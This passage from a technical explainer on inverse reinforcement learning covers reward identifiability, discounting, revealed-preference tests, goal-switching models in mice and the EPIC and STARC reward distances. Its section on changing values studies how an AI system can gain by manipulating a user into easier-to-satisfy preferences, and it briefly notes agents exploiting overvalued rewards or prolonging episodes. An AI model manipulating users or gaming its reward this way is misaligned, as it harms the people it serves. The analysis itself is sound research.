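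Another reply is to examine how the agent makes its decisions. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand, but Bob is playing as though his is stronger. She can call (match his bet) or fold. She may want to win money or to flatter Bob by letting him win. In this hand, the two rewards are exact opposites.

Suppose Alice calls in a poker game against Bob. The call alone doesn't show whether she wanted the money or wanted Bob to win, but how she estimated her chances does. If she judged by the cards, she expected to win, so she wanted the money. If she judged by Bob's confidence, she expected to lose, so she wanted him to win.

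This works only if the observer knows what each part of the calculation represents. A line of code labelled "probability of winning" might calculate something else, and a human brain has no labels.

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares rewards inferred from the spontaneous behaviour of mice with dopamine levels recorded in their brains at the same time. The correlation was about 0.3, so a linear relationship would account for only about 9% of the variation in dopamine. This gives some support to the inferred rewards, though treating dopamine as a measure of reward is an assumption.

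### Learning the planner from tasks with known rewards

An observer who knows what an agent wants in some tasks can use those tasks to learn how it plans. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues. A server presumably wants to win the game, so the researchers fixed the reward at 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. They could then infer what the servers believed about how serve direction affects their chance of winning.

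Shah and colleagues tested a general version of this idea. They simulated agents in 14-by-14 grids where seven squares carried a positive or negative reward. Some agents were rational. Others looked only a few steps ahead, misjudged the risk of slipping, or were tempted by small rewards on the way to large ones. Each type also had a noisy version.

The first method trained a neural network to imitate the agent's planning on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then used the network to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. The second method, which had no known rewards, started with a network trained to plan optimally, then adjusted the network and the estimated rewards together to fit the behaviour. Two comparison methods trained the same kind of network using a fixed assumption about the agent, and a third replaced the network with an exact planning calculation.

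The table shows the return from planning with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. "Naive" agents don't foresee that they will give in to temptation.

| Agent | Assumed optimal | Assumed noisy | Learned from known rewards | Started optimal, then adjusted | Exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
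| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Noisy but otherwise rational | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Noisy and naive | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Average of all 12 types | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

On average, learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions. But Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using a neural network is much larger than this benefit, because the exact calculation reached 98.1% for the optimal agent and the learned planner only 86.9%. Their conclusion holds for most agents without noise. For the noisy rational agent, though, the exact calculation reached only 8.7%, and its average across all agents was lower than either learning method's. An exact planner is better only when its assumption about noise is roughly right.

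Another test nearly demonstrates Armstrong and Mindermann's argument in practice. When the second method started from a random planner instead of an optimal one, the rewards it inferred were almost useless on their own, earning just 2.6% of the maximum. Yet the planner and reward together predicted an optimal agent's actions in new grids with 72.4% accuracy, compared with 63.6% for the original version.

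Known rewards can therefore get around the impossibility result, but only if someone knows the rewards in the first tasks and the agent plans in the same way in the later ones. Shah and colleagues consider the second condition a strong assumption, because people may use different rules of thumb in different areas of life. They also tested the method only on simulated agents, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would work on people.

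### When the behavioural model is wrong

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that a complete model of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology. In practice, then, every behavioural model is misspecified to some degree, so the important question is whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward.

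Whether a wrong assumption changes the best policy depends on the error. In the running example, if the observer knows that y is worth 0 in both states, assuming the wrong amount of noise only rescales the inferred rewards, so the best policy stays the same.

A mistake about foresight is more serious. An observer who assumes the agent never looks ahead would infer that R is worth 0.89 more than L, when R is actually worth 1 less.

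Mistakes about which options were available can be just as bad. Suppose x is unavailable on half of the visits to C and the observer doesn't know this. The agent would pick y about 51% of the time, so the observer would infer that x and y are worth almost the same, although x is worth 4 more. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites work by Freedman and colleagues, who found that such errors are sometimes catastrophic. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* similarly warns that in travel data, a flexible reward can absorb the effects of congestion, unavailable routes and recording errors.

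A bias does little harm if the observer models it correctly, and it may even help. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes an agent that has two possible rewards and is near a dangerous hole. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its choice reveals nothing about the rewards. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, revealing its preference.

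### Agents whose plans change as time passes

In economics, exponential discounting means reducing a reward's value by a constant factor for each step of delay. People often don't discount this way. Shah and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but, 30 days later, takes the $100 rather than wait another day for the $110.

Hyperbolic discounting fits this pattern better. It gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how quickly the weight falls. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate it with a gym and k = 1. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits 30. Going home is worth 0. Before buying, the full plan is worth

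−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so it beats going home. After buying, the rest of the plan is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1

so going home is better. The rewards haven't changed, but the preferred action has. What the agent does depends on how it handles this conflict:

| Agent | How it plans | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Keeps to its original plan | Buys a membership and exercises |
| Naive | Makes a new plan at each step and expects to follow it | Buys a membership, then goes home |
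| Sophisticated | Predicts what it will do later and plans around it | Goes home immediately |

An observer who assumed exponential discounting would misread the naive agent. If going home is worth 0, buying a membership and then leaving is optimal only if the purchase is worth at least 0, so the observer would conclude that the agent didn't mind paying for a membership it didn't use. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads to such reversals, so with any other kind, the observer has to choose which of the three agents to model. Skalse and Abate leave open which one best matches people.

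They also prove that knowing the discounting rule doesn't remove the ambiguity. If the naive or sophisticated agent makes noisy choices, even unlimited data leave one number per state undetermined, as with ordinary potential shaping. This ambiguity matters when the observer wants to plan for the agent with a different discounting rule, perhaps to help it avoid temptation.

In the running example, k = 1, so the agent gives the second step half the weight of the first. If the reward for R rises from 0 to 2 and the rewards for x and y at C each fall by 4, to 0 and −4, the agent's choices stay the same, because it counts the later drop of 4 as 2, which cancels the 2 added to R. But if both steps count in full, R followed by x now totals 2 instead of 4, and L followed by x becomes the best trajectory with 3. An observer with a perfect record of the agent's choices therefore couldn't tell which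 of these two trajectories would serve the agent better without discounting.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly every environment with episodes of limited length, unless both discounting rules give the next step the same weight relative to the current one.

### Testing whether any fixed preferences fit

Economists can test for fixed preferences without choosing a particular reward function. Paul Samuelson's idea of revealed preference was that a buyer who chooses one bundle of goods when another is affordable likes the first at least as much. In 1967, Sydney Afriat worked out which finite lists of purchases are consistent with one fixed utility function, the economist's counterpart of a reward. Hal Varian turned the result into a practical test in 1982.

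Suppose someone buys tea and coffee in two weeks:

| Week | Price of tea | Price of coffee | Purchase | Cost | Cost of the other week's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 tea, 2 coffees | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 teas, 1 coffee | 5 | 4 |

In week 1, the buyer chose the first bundle when they could have bought the second with money to spare. Assuming that they always want more of something, they must have preferred the first. In week 2, the bundles were reversed, so they must have preferred the second. No fixed utility function over tea and coffee can explain both purchases.

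Afriat's condition expresses this in numbers. A fixed utility function exists if we can find a utility u for each purchase, and a positive value λ for an extra unit of money in each week, such that for every pair of weeks i and j

uⱼ ≤ uᵢ + λᵢ × (cost of purchase j at week i's prices − cost of purchase i at week i's prices)

Here the condition requires u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −λ₁ − λ₂, which is impossible because λ₁ and λ₂ are both positive. With more purchases, Varian's test checks for longer cycles of the same kind.

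Afriat also proposed measuring how badly the data fail by finding the largest share of each budget that we can count without creating a contradiction. In the example, this share is 80%, so the buyer wasted up to 20% of their money by the standards of any fixed preferences.

Passing the test is weak evidence of fixed values when the data could hardly have failed it. For example, no contradiction can arise if a buyer gets richer every year and each year buys something they couldn't have afforded in any earlier year. Failing the test doesn't prove that values changed, since the buyer may have made a mistake or had guests who preferred tea. The test also depends on the assumption that people buy what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this as a reasonable approximation in many cases, but point out that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal didn't necessarily want to fail.

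The running example has no prices, so if an agent sometimes picks x and sometimes y at B, we can always explain its choices by saying it is indifferent between them. To detect a change in its values at B, we need a model of noisy choice.

### A preference that reverses

Suppose the record contains 100 visits to B. The agent picks x in 44 of the first 50 and in only 6 of the last 50. Overall, it picks x exactly half the time, so a noisy-choice model with one fixed reward gives x and y equal values. But the agent strongly preferred x in the first half, when x was worth ln(44/6) = 2.0 more than y, and strongly preferred y in the second half, when x was worth 2.0 less.

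We can compare the two explanations by their log-likelihoods, the logarithms of the probabilities they give to the observed choices:

- One fixed reward: 100 × ln 0.5 = −69.3
- Two phases: 2 × (44 × ln 0.88 + 6 × ln 0.12) = −36.7

The difference of 32.6 means that the observed choices are about 150 trillion times as probable with two phases as with one. Dividing by 99 to allow for a search over every possible switching point still leaves a ratio of more than a trillion. If the choices are independent and noisy, a single fixed preference between x and y is not a credible explanation.

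But the comparison doesn't prove that the agent's values changed. A fixed reward could depend on the episode number, with x worth 2 more than y up to episode 50 and 2 less afterwards. This reward makes the same predictions as the model with changing values, so its log-likelihood is also −36.7. A fixed reward could also depend on a hidden state. For example, if x provides water and y provides food, the agent may have been thirsty in the first phase and hungry in the second, but valued water when thirsty and food when hungry throughout.

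The planner could have changed instead. An agent with a fixed preference for x might have become anti-rational after episode 50, or started to believe that the two actions had swapped effects. The data therefore rule out only the combination of a fixed reward over the chosen features and a fixed planner.

An experiment could separate some of these explanations. If making the agent thirsty again brought back its preference for x, thirst would be a better explanation than a permanent change in values. A record of past behaviour can separate these two explanations only if thirst happened to vary independently of time.

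### Changing goals in mice

In *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022) applied similar models to records of two groups of ten mice that moved freely for seven hours through a dark labyrinth with 127 locations. One group had restricted access to water and could drink at a port in the maze.

Their model combines a few goal maps, each of which gives every location a reward. One map might reward the water port and another the way home. The reward at time t is a weighted sum:

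reward of location s at time t = α₁(t) × u₁(s) + α₂(t) × u₂(s) + …

Each u is a fixed map, and each α is a weight that varies over time. Without further limits, the model would need a separate reward for every location at every moment. Ashwood and colleagues therefore use only a few maps and assume that each weight changes by a small random amount at each step. The method alternates between improving the maps and improving the weights.

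In a simulation with known goals, it recovered both accurately from 160 trajectories, apart from shifts and rescalings that don't affect behaviour. For the thirsty mice, it found one map centred on water and another on home.

Assuming gradual change is reasonable for thirst or fatigue, but it would blur a sudden reversal like the one at B. In the simulation, a weight typically changed by 0.09 per step, so a jump from 2 to −2 would be about 45 times that size. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) instead lets the agent switch between goals, each with its own reward, and the chance of a switch depends only on the current goal. Ke et al. (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, also take recent history into account and report a better fit than models without it.

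Including history in the state quickly increases the computation needed. Adding just the previous location turns the labyrinth's 127 states into 16,129. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) instead uses a small recurrent network that summarises the past and gives each possible goal a probability. The method then updates these probabilities according to how well each goal predicts the mouse's action. For example, if the network gives water and home equal probability, and the action has a probability of 0.8 under the water goal and 0.2 under the home goal, the step counts as 80% water-seeking. The method uses these percentages to re-estimate the reward for each goal, then repeats the process.

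With three goals, which Sheng and colleagues identify as water, home and exploration, the model had a log-likelihood of −0.65 on held-out data from the thirsty mice, compared with −0.73 for the model of Ke et al. If these are averages per step, as their size suggests, the typical probability of the observed action rose from about 48% to 52%. Some of that gain may be artificial, because the network's input at each step includes the action the mouse has just taken. This would give the network an unfair advantage unless the scoring left that action out.

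Even a real improvement wouldn't show that the mice changed their values. They could collect water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that left the port after drinking may have wanted water just as much but known that none was available yet. A fixed reward could explain this if the state included the time since the last drink.

The number of goals is also partly the researcher's choice. The fit kept improving as Sheng and colleagues added goals, though only slightly after the fourth. They chose three partly to allow comparison with earlier work. When they applied the method to people operating a robot arm, it divided the demonstrations into approaching, grasping, carrying and idling. Someone who moves a cup probably has one aim throughout, so these "intentions" may be stages of a single plan.

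### Which values to act on

If someone's values really have changed, even an accurate record doesn't determine which values to act on. In the running example, we could follow the agent's early preference for x or its later preference for y. Averaging the two would treat the agent as indifferent, which it never was. The latest preference is often the natural choice, but less so if the change came from addiction or manipulation.

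The problem is harder when the system that acts on people's preferences can also change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows that methods which assume fixed preferences can reward an AI system for influencing its users in ways they wouldn't want. The paper also compares eight definitions of what it would mean to serve someone whose preferences change. Each one either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful.

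Armstrong and Mindermann describe how the incentive can arise even when a system has almost certainly identified the right values. Suppose the best it can do for a person's present preferences is worth 4. It could also manipulate the person into wanting something much easier to provide, which would be worth 13 by the new preferences and 3.5 by the old ones. If the system gives the new preferences even a 10% chance of being the person's real values, manipulation has an expected value of

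0.1 × 13 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.45

which is more than 4. The person's later behaviour would then fit the new preferences perfectly. To classify the change as manipulation, an observer needs a judgement about which influences on a person are legitimate, and the record of behaviour doesn't contain one.

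## Testing a recovered reward before relying on it

A reward that fits its data can still fail when used to train an agent or explain what happened. The easiest checks use scored trajectories that already exist. Others need people to label steps, or an environment in which to train a new agent.

### Predicting scores

The simplest check is to set some complete trajectories aside before the fit, add up the recovered rewards along each one, and compare the total with that trajectory's score. The error should be well below the error from always predicting the average score. If one person produced several trajectories, they should all go on the same side of the split. Otherwise the model may pick up traits of that person that happen to go with high scores.

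When behaviour has no scores, the equivalent test is to predict held-out choices. Passing it is weaker evidence, because a nearly useless reward can still predict many actions when paired with its planner, as in the experiment by Shah and colleagues. Holding out the latest part of the record as well as a random part can reveal a change in values.

These tests cover only behaviour like that in the record. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that training an agent on the reward changes its behaviour, and the reward may be wrong in the situations the agent then reaches. Trajectories from a different policy make a better test. In the earlier record, a lamp was on whenever the agent chose x, so held-out trajectories from that agent would never include L followed by x with the lamp off. The rewards fitted to the record predict a score of 1.14 for that case, but the true score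 is 3.

Testing a recovered reward on trajectories from a different policy helps only if that policy reaches the places where the reward is wrong. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, demonstrated this in a maze where an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They built a reward called Mirage, which matched the true reward except near one distant spot, where it was higher than at the goal. On random trajectories, which rarely went there, the correlation between Mirage's returns and the true ones works out at 0.998. On a mixture of random and expert trajectories, it was still 0.94. But an agent trained on Mirage scored −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward.

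In the running example, RUDDER's rewards for L and R are wrong but predict every score correctly, so testing new policies in the same environment cannot expose the error. Changing the environment so that L leads to C would expose it, because L followed by y would then score 1, but RUDDER's rewards predict 0.

### Labelling steps

If people can judge individual steps, a few labels may be enough to determine the rewards that the scores do not. In the running example, one label on each branch is enough. Labelling L as 1 fixes both rewards at B, and labelling x at C as 4 fixes the rewards for R and for y at C. RUDDER gives each of these two labelled steps a reward of 2, so either label would reveal an error in its rewards. Asking people only how much better x is than y at C would not help, because the scores already determine that difference.

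The labellers also need to know exactly what they are judging. A labeller who gave R credit for the better prospects at C might rate L and R equally, which would seem to confirm RUDDER's rewards.

### Training a new agent

The most common test is to train a policy on the recovered reward and measure its return under the true reward. Gleave and colleagues explain that a good reward looks bad in this test if the training algorithm fails to maximise it, and a bad reward can look good if its errors don't affect the best policy. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the recovered reward ranks A first and C above B. The agent still goes to A, so the error appears only when A is unavailable.

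A test of a recovered reward should train a new agent on it from scratch. In the maze, the policy that AIRL trained alongside one of its rewards scored −5.4, about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. A new agent trained on the same AIRL reward scored −27.3. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the reward was reasonable along the first policy's route but not on the other transitions a new agent tries.

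Small differences in return may come from the training algorithm rather than the reward. When the researchers moved the wall, agents trained on the true reward averaged a return of −6.6, while agents trained on a reward learned from comparisons averaged −5.0. The true reward can't be less accurate than an estimate of it, so a gap of that size is poor evidence about which reward is better.

### Repeating the fit

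Refitting with other random seeds and at least one other type of model helps show which step rewards the data determine. If a reward changes a lot between equally good fits, the data don't determine it. But a stable reward can still be wrong, since ridge regression produces the same wrong values for L and R every time.

A more demanding version of this test finds the highest and lowest reward one step can have while still matching the scores. In the running example, L's reward can be arbitrarily high or low, but the gap between x and y at B is always 2.

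Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards learned by different methods and treating the larger groups as more likely to be correct. This is reasonable when the methods make unrelated errors. In the running example, grouping would favour the wrong answer, because ridge regression, RUDDER and maximum causal entropy all assign equal value to L and R.

### Why plain correlation misleads

The correlation between step values can understate how similar two rewards are. Across the six steps of the running example, RUDDER's rewards have a correlation of only 0.52 with the true ones, yet they reproduce every score and have the same best trajectory.

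Conversely, recovered rewards can correlate strongly with the true rewards and still train a worse agent. Suppose another method recovers every true reward exactly, except that it assigns 2.5 instead of 4 to x at C. Its rewards have a correlation of 0.96 with the true ones, but they rank L then x above R then x, so an agent trained on them would earn a true reward of 3 instead of 4.

Correlating whole returns instead of step rewards gives 1.00 for RUDDER and 0.93 for the altered reward, which ranks them correctly. However, Gleave and colleagues show that this measure becomes unreliable when episodes start in different states. Potential shaping then changes the returns by different amounts, and the correlation can take almost any value.

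### EPIC

Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which Gleave and colleagues introduced, first removes the effect of potential shaping. It replaces the reward for going from state s to state s′ with

reward + γ × (average reward from s′) − (average reward from s) − γ × (overall average reward)

The averages are over randomly drawn actions and next states. If shaping raises the potential of s′, the reward for arriving there rises, but the average reward from s′ falls by enough to cancel the change. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 to 1 and does not depend on the scale of either reward.

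Gleave and colleagues prove that, for an agent that follows the best policy for the recovered reward, the loss in true return is at most

16 × K × (size of the true reward) × distance / (1 − γ)

K is large if the chosen transitions rarely include those that the best policies use. The bound is loose, because with γ = 0.99 it multiplies the distance by at least 1,600 when K is 1 or more. The choice of transitions also matters in practice. EPIC put Mirage 0.02 from the true reward on random trajectories, but 0.40 away on the mixture of random and expert ones.

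EPIC draws next states at random, so it also uses transitions that never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward may be inaccurate on these transitions because its training data contained none of them. The paper proposes a distance, DARD, that accounts for transition probabilities. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of comparing rewards when few transitions are available.

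### STARC

Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) removes both potential shaping and S'-redistribution. One version works in three stages:

1. Choose a fixed policy, such as random choice, and calculate the value of each state under each reward.
2. Replace each step's reward with its advantage under that policy.
3. Divide each set of advantages by its size, the square root of the sum of squares, and measure the distance between the two sets.

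In the running example, the true rewards and RUDDER's both have advantages of 0 for L and R, 1 and −1 for x and y at B, and 2 and −2 for x and y at C. The distance is therefore zero. (The theorems concern discounted episodes that never end, but the calculation works the same way here.)

| Measure | RUDDER's rewards | True rewards, but 2.5 for x at C |
|---|---|---|
| Best trajectory | R, then x (correct) | L, then x (wrong) |
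| Correlation of step rewards | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| STARC distance | 0 | 0.31 |
| STARC distance, destinations swapped | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| EPIC distance, all six steps weighted equally | 0.25 | 0.14 |

EPIC puts RUDDER's rewards further from the true reward because its calculation doesn't depend on L always leading to B. The EPIC distance is therefore a poor guide to how the rewards perform in the original environment, but it is useful for detecting problems in other environments. After the swap, for example, RUDDER's rewards wrongly rank R then y above L then y, while the altered reward ranks all four trajectories correctly. The user should calculate the STARC distance using the transition probabilities of the environment where the reward will be used.

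Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance of zero means that two rewards rank all policies in the same order. For larger distances, suppose the recovered reward prefers one policy to another. Switching to the preferred policy can lose at most

U × (best true return − worst true return) × distance

where U is a constant. They also prove a matching lower bound, so a large distance guarantees that some such switch causes a substantial loss. EPIC has no such lower bound. Its upper bound is also less informative, because it depends on the size of the true reward, which can be huge even when all policies have nearly the same return.

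To compare the measures, Skalse and colleagues generated 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states. Each measure's correlation with the actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. Estimates from samples are less reliable. In the robot task Reacher, the estimated STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was about 0.9, although the real distance is zero. The estimate was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the true reward with its sign reversed, so the rewards were still ranked in a sensible order. Estimating the distance to a shaped copy first gives a baseline for judging the other estimates.

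All these distances compare two rewards, and someone with only old trajectories doesn't have the true one. They can still use these distances to compare repeated fits. They could also fit a reference reward to a large, carefully labelled data set and compare the recovered reward with that. By the triangle inequality, the recovered reward's EPIC distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the reference plus the reference's distance from the true reward.

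### Warning signs

During training, it helps to plot the agent's return under the recovered reward alongside its true return. If neither rises, the training algorithm may be failing. If the recovered return keeps rising while the true return stalls, the agent has probably found steps the reward overvalues, as with Mirage.

Another bad sign is a recovered reward that gives one action more credit than another in the same state when neither can affect the outcome. The record may already contain such states, for example after the result is final, or the researcher can add a dummy choice that does nothing. A bonus that is the same for every action in the state can be harmless, since it may come from potential shaping.

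The recovered reward may also depend on episode length. Suppose the score is a survey answer that averages 4, and every episode has 12 steps. A regression without a separate constant may give each step about a third of a point just for occurring. This is harmless while episode length is fixed, but an agent that could prolong its episodes would learn to do so. Fitting short and long episodes separately, where the record has both, can reveal the problem.

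### Dividing a weekly outcome among twelve decisions

*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a trial with heart patients, planned to start in autumn 2026. An app decides twice a day, from Monday to Saturday, whether to suggest some activity. The outcome is a weekly survey of how participants feel about being active, so 12 decisions share one score.

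The system divides the score in two stages. Some measurements arrive only once a day, such as how participants expect their next activity to feel, and the first stage splits each of these between the morning and afternoon decisions. The second stage calculates a reward for every decision from these shares and other information about the participant. It chooses the weights to minimise

(sum of the 12 rewards − weekly score)² + penalty for moving away from earlier estimates

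added up over the weeks so far. This is the ridge regression described earlier, except that the penalty pulls the weights towards estimates from a previous trial instead of towards zero. Those estimates matter a great deal, because the model has about 20 weights and each participant provides at most 36 weekly scores.

The researchers also used the previous trial to build a simulator. Of 43 people who completed that trial, they excluded eight for insufficient data and seven whose survey scores were already very high. They then simulated each of the remaining 28 participants 100 times and checked how often the real measurements fell within the simulator's 95% intervals. On average, the intervals contained 92.7% of the weekly scores and 89.9% of the step counts.

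This is encouraging, but the simulator had been fitted to the same 28 people, so the figures show only that it can reproduce their data. They don't test whether it can predict new participants. Wide intervals would also contain most measurements without being very informative.

Liu and colleagues next ran 200 simulated trials with 75 participants each. Only the version of the system that combined the divided rewards with potential shaping did better than sending suggestions at random. The gain was small except in a simulator where they had strengthened the effect of suggestions on step counts and expected feelings. That simulator suits the reward model particularly well because the model uses both.

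These simulations test the policy, and only indirectly the 12 rewards. A more direct test would repeat a simulated week with one suggestion removed and compare the average change in the score with the reward for that suggestion. But the simulator and the learning system share the same assumptions about what affects what, so this test could miss a mistake in those assumptions. The real trial can avoid this problem because the app will keep the probability of each suggestion between 10% and 90% whenever suggestions are switched on, so researchers can compare similar occasions with and without a suggestion.

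### What to report

A reward meant to explain someone's behaviour needs more evidence than one used only for training. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites evidence that human behaviour differs observably from data simulated with the standard behavioural models, so a method that works on simulated demonstrators may not work on people.

Anyone who publishes a recovered reward should therefore give readers enough information to judge whether it suits their purpose. The table shows what this would involve for RUDDER's rewards in the running example:

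| What to state | In the running example |
|---|---|
| Data source | Exact scores for all four trajectories, from an agent that chose by tossing a coin |
| Sum assumption, or behavioural model if there are no scores | Each score is the sum of two step rewards, which depend only on the state and action |
| Set of equivalent rewards | Any number can move between L and both actions at B, and another between R and both actions at C, so the scores don't show whether L was worth more than R |
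| Coverage | The record includes every available action in every state, but never L leading to C or R leading to B |
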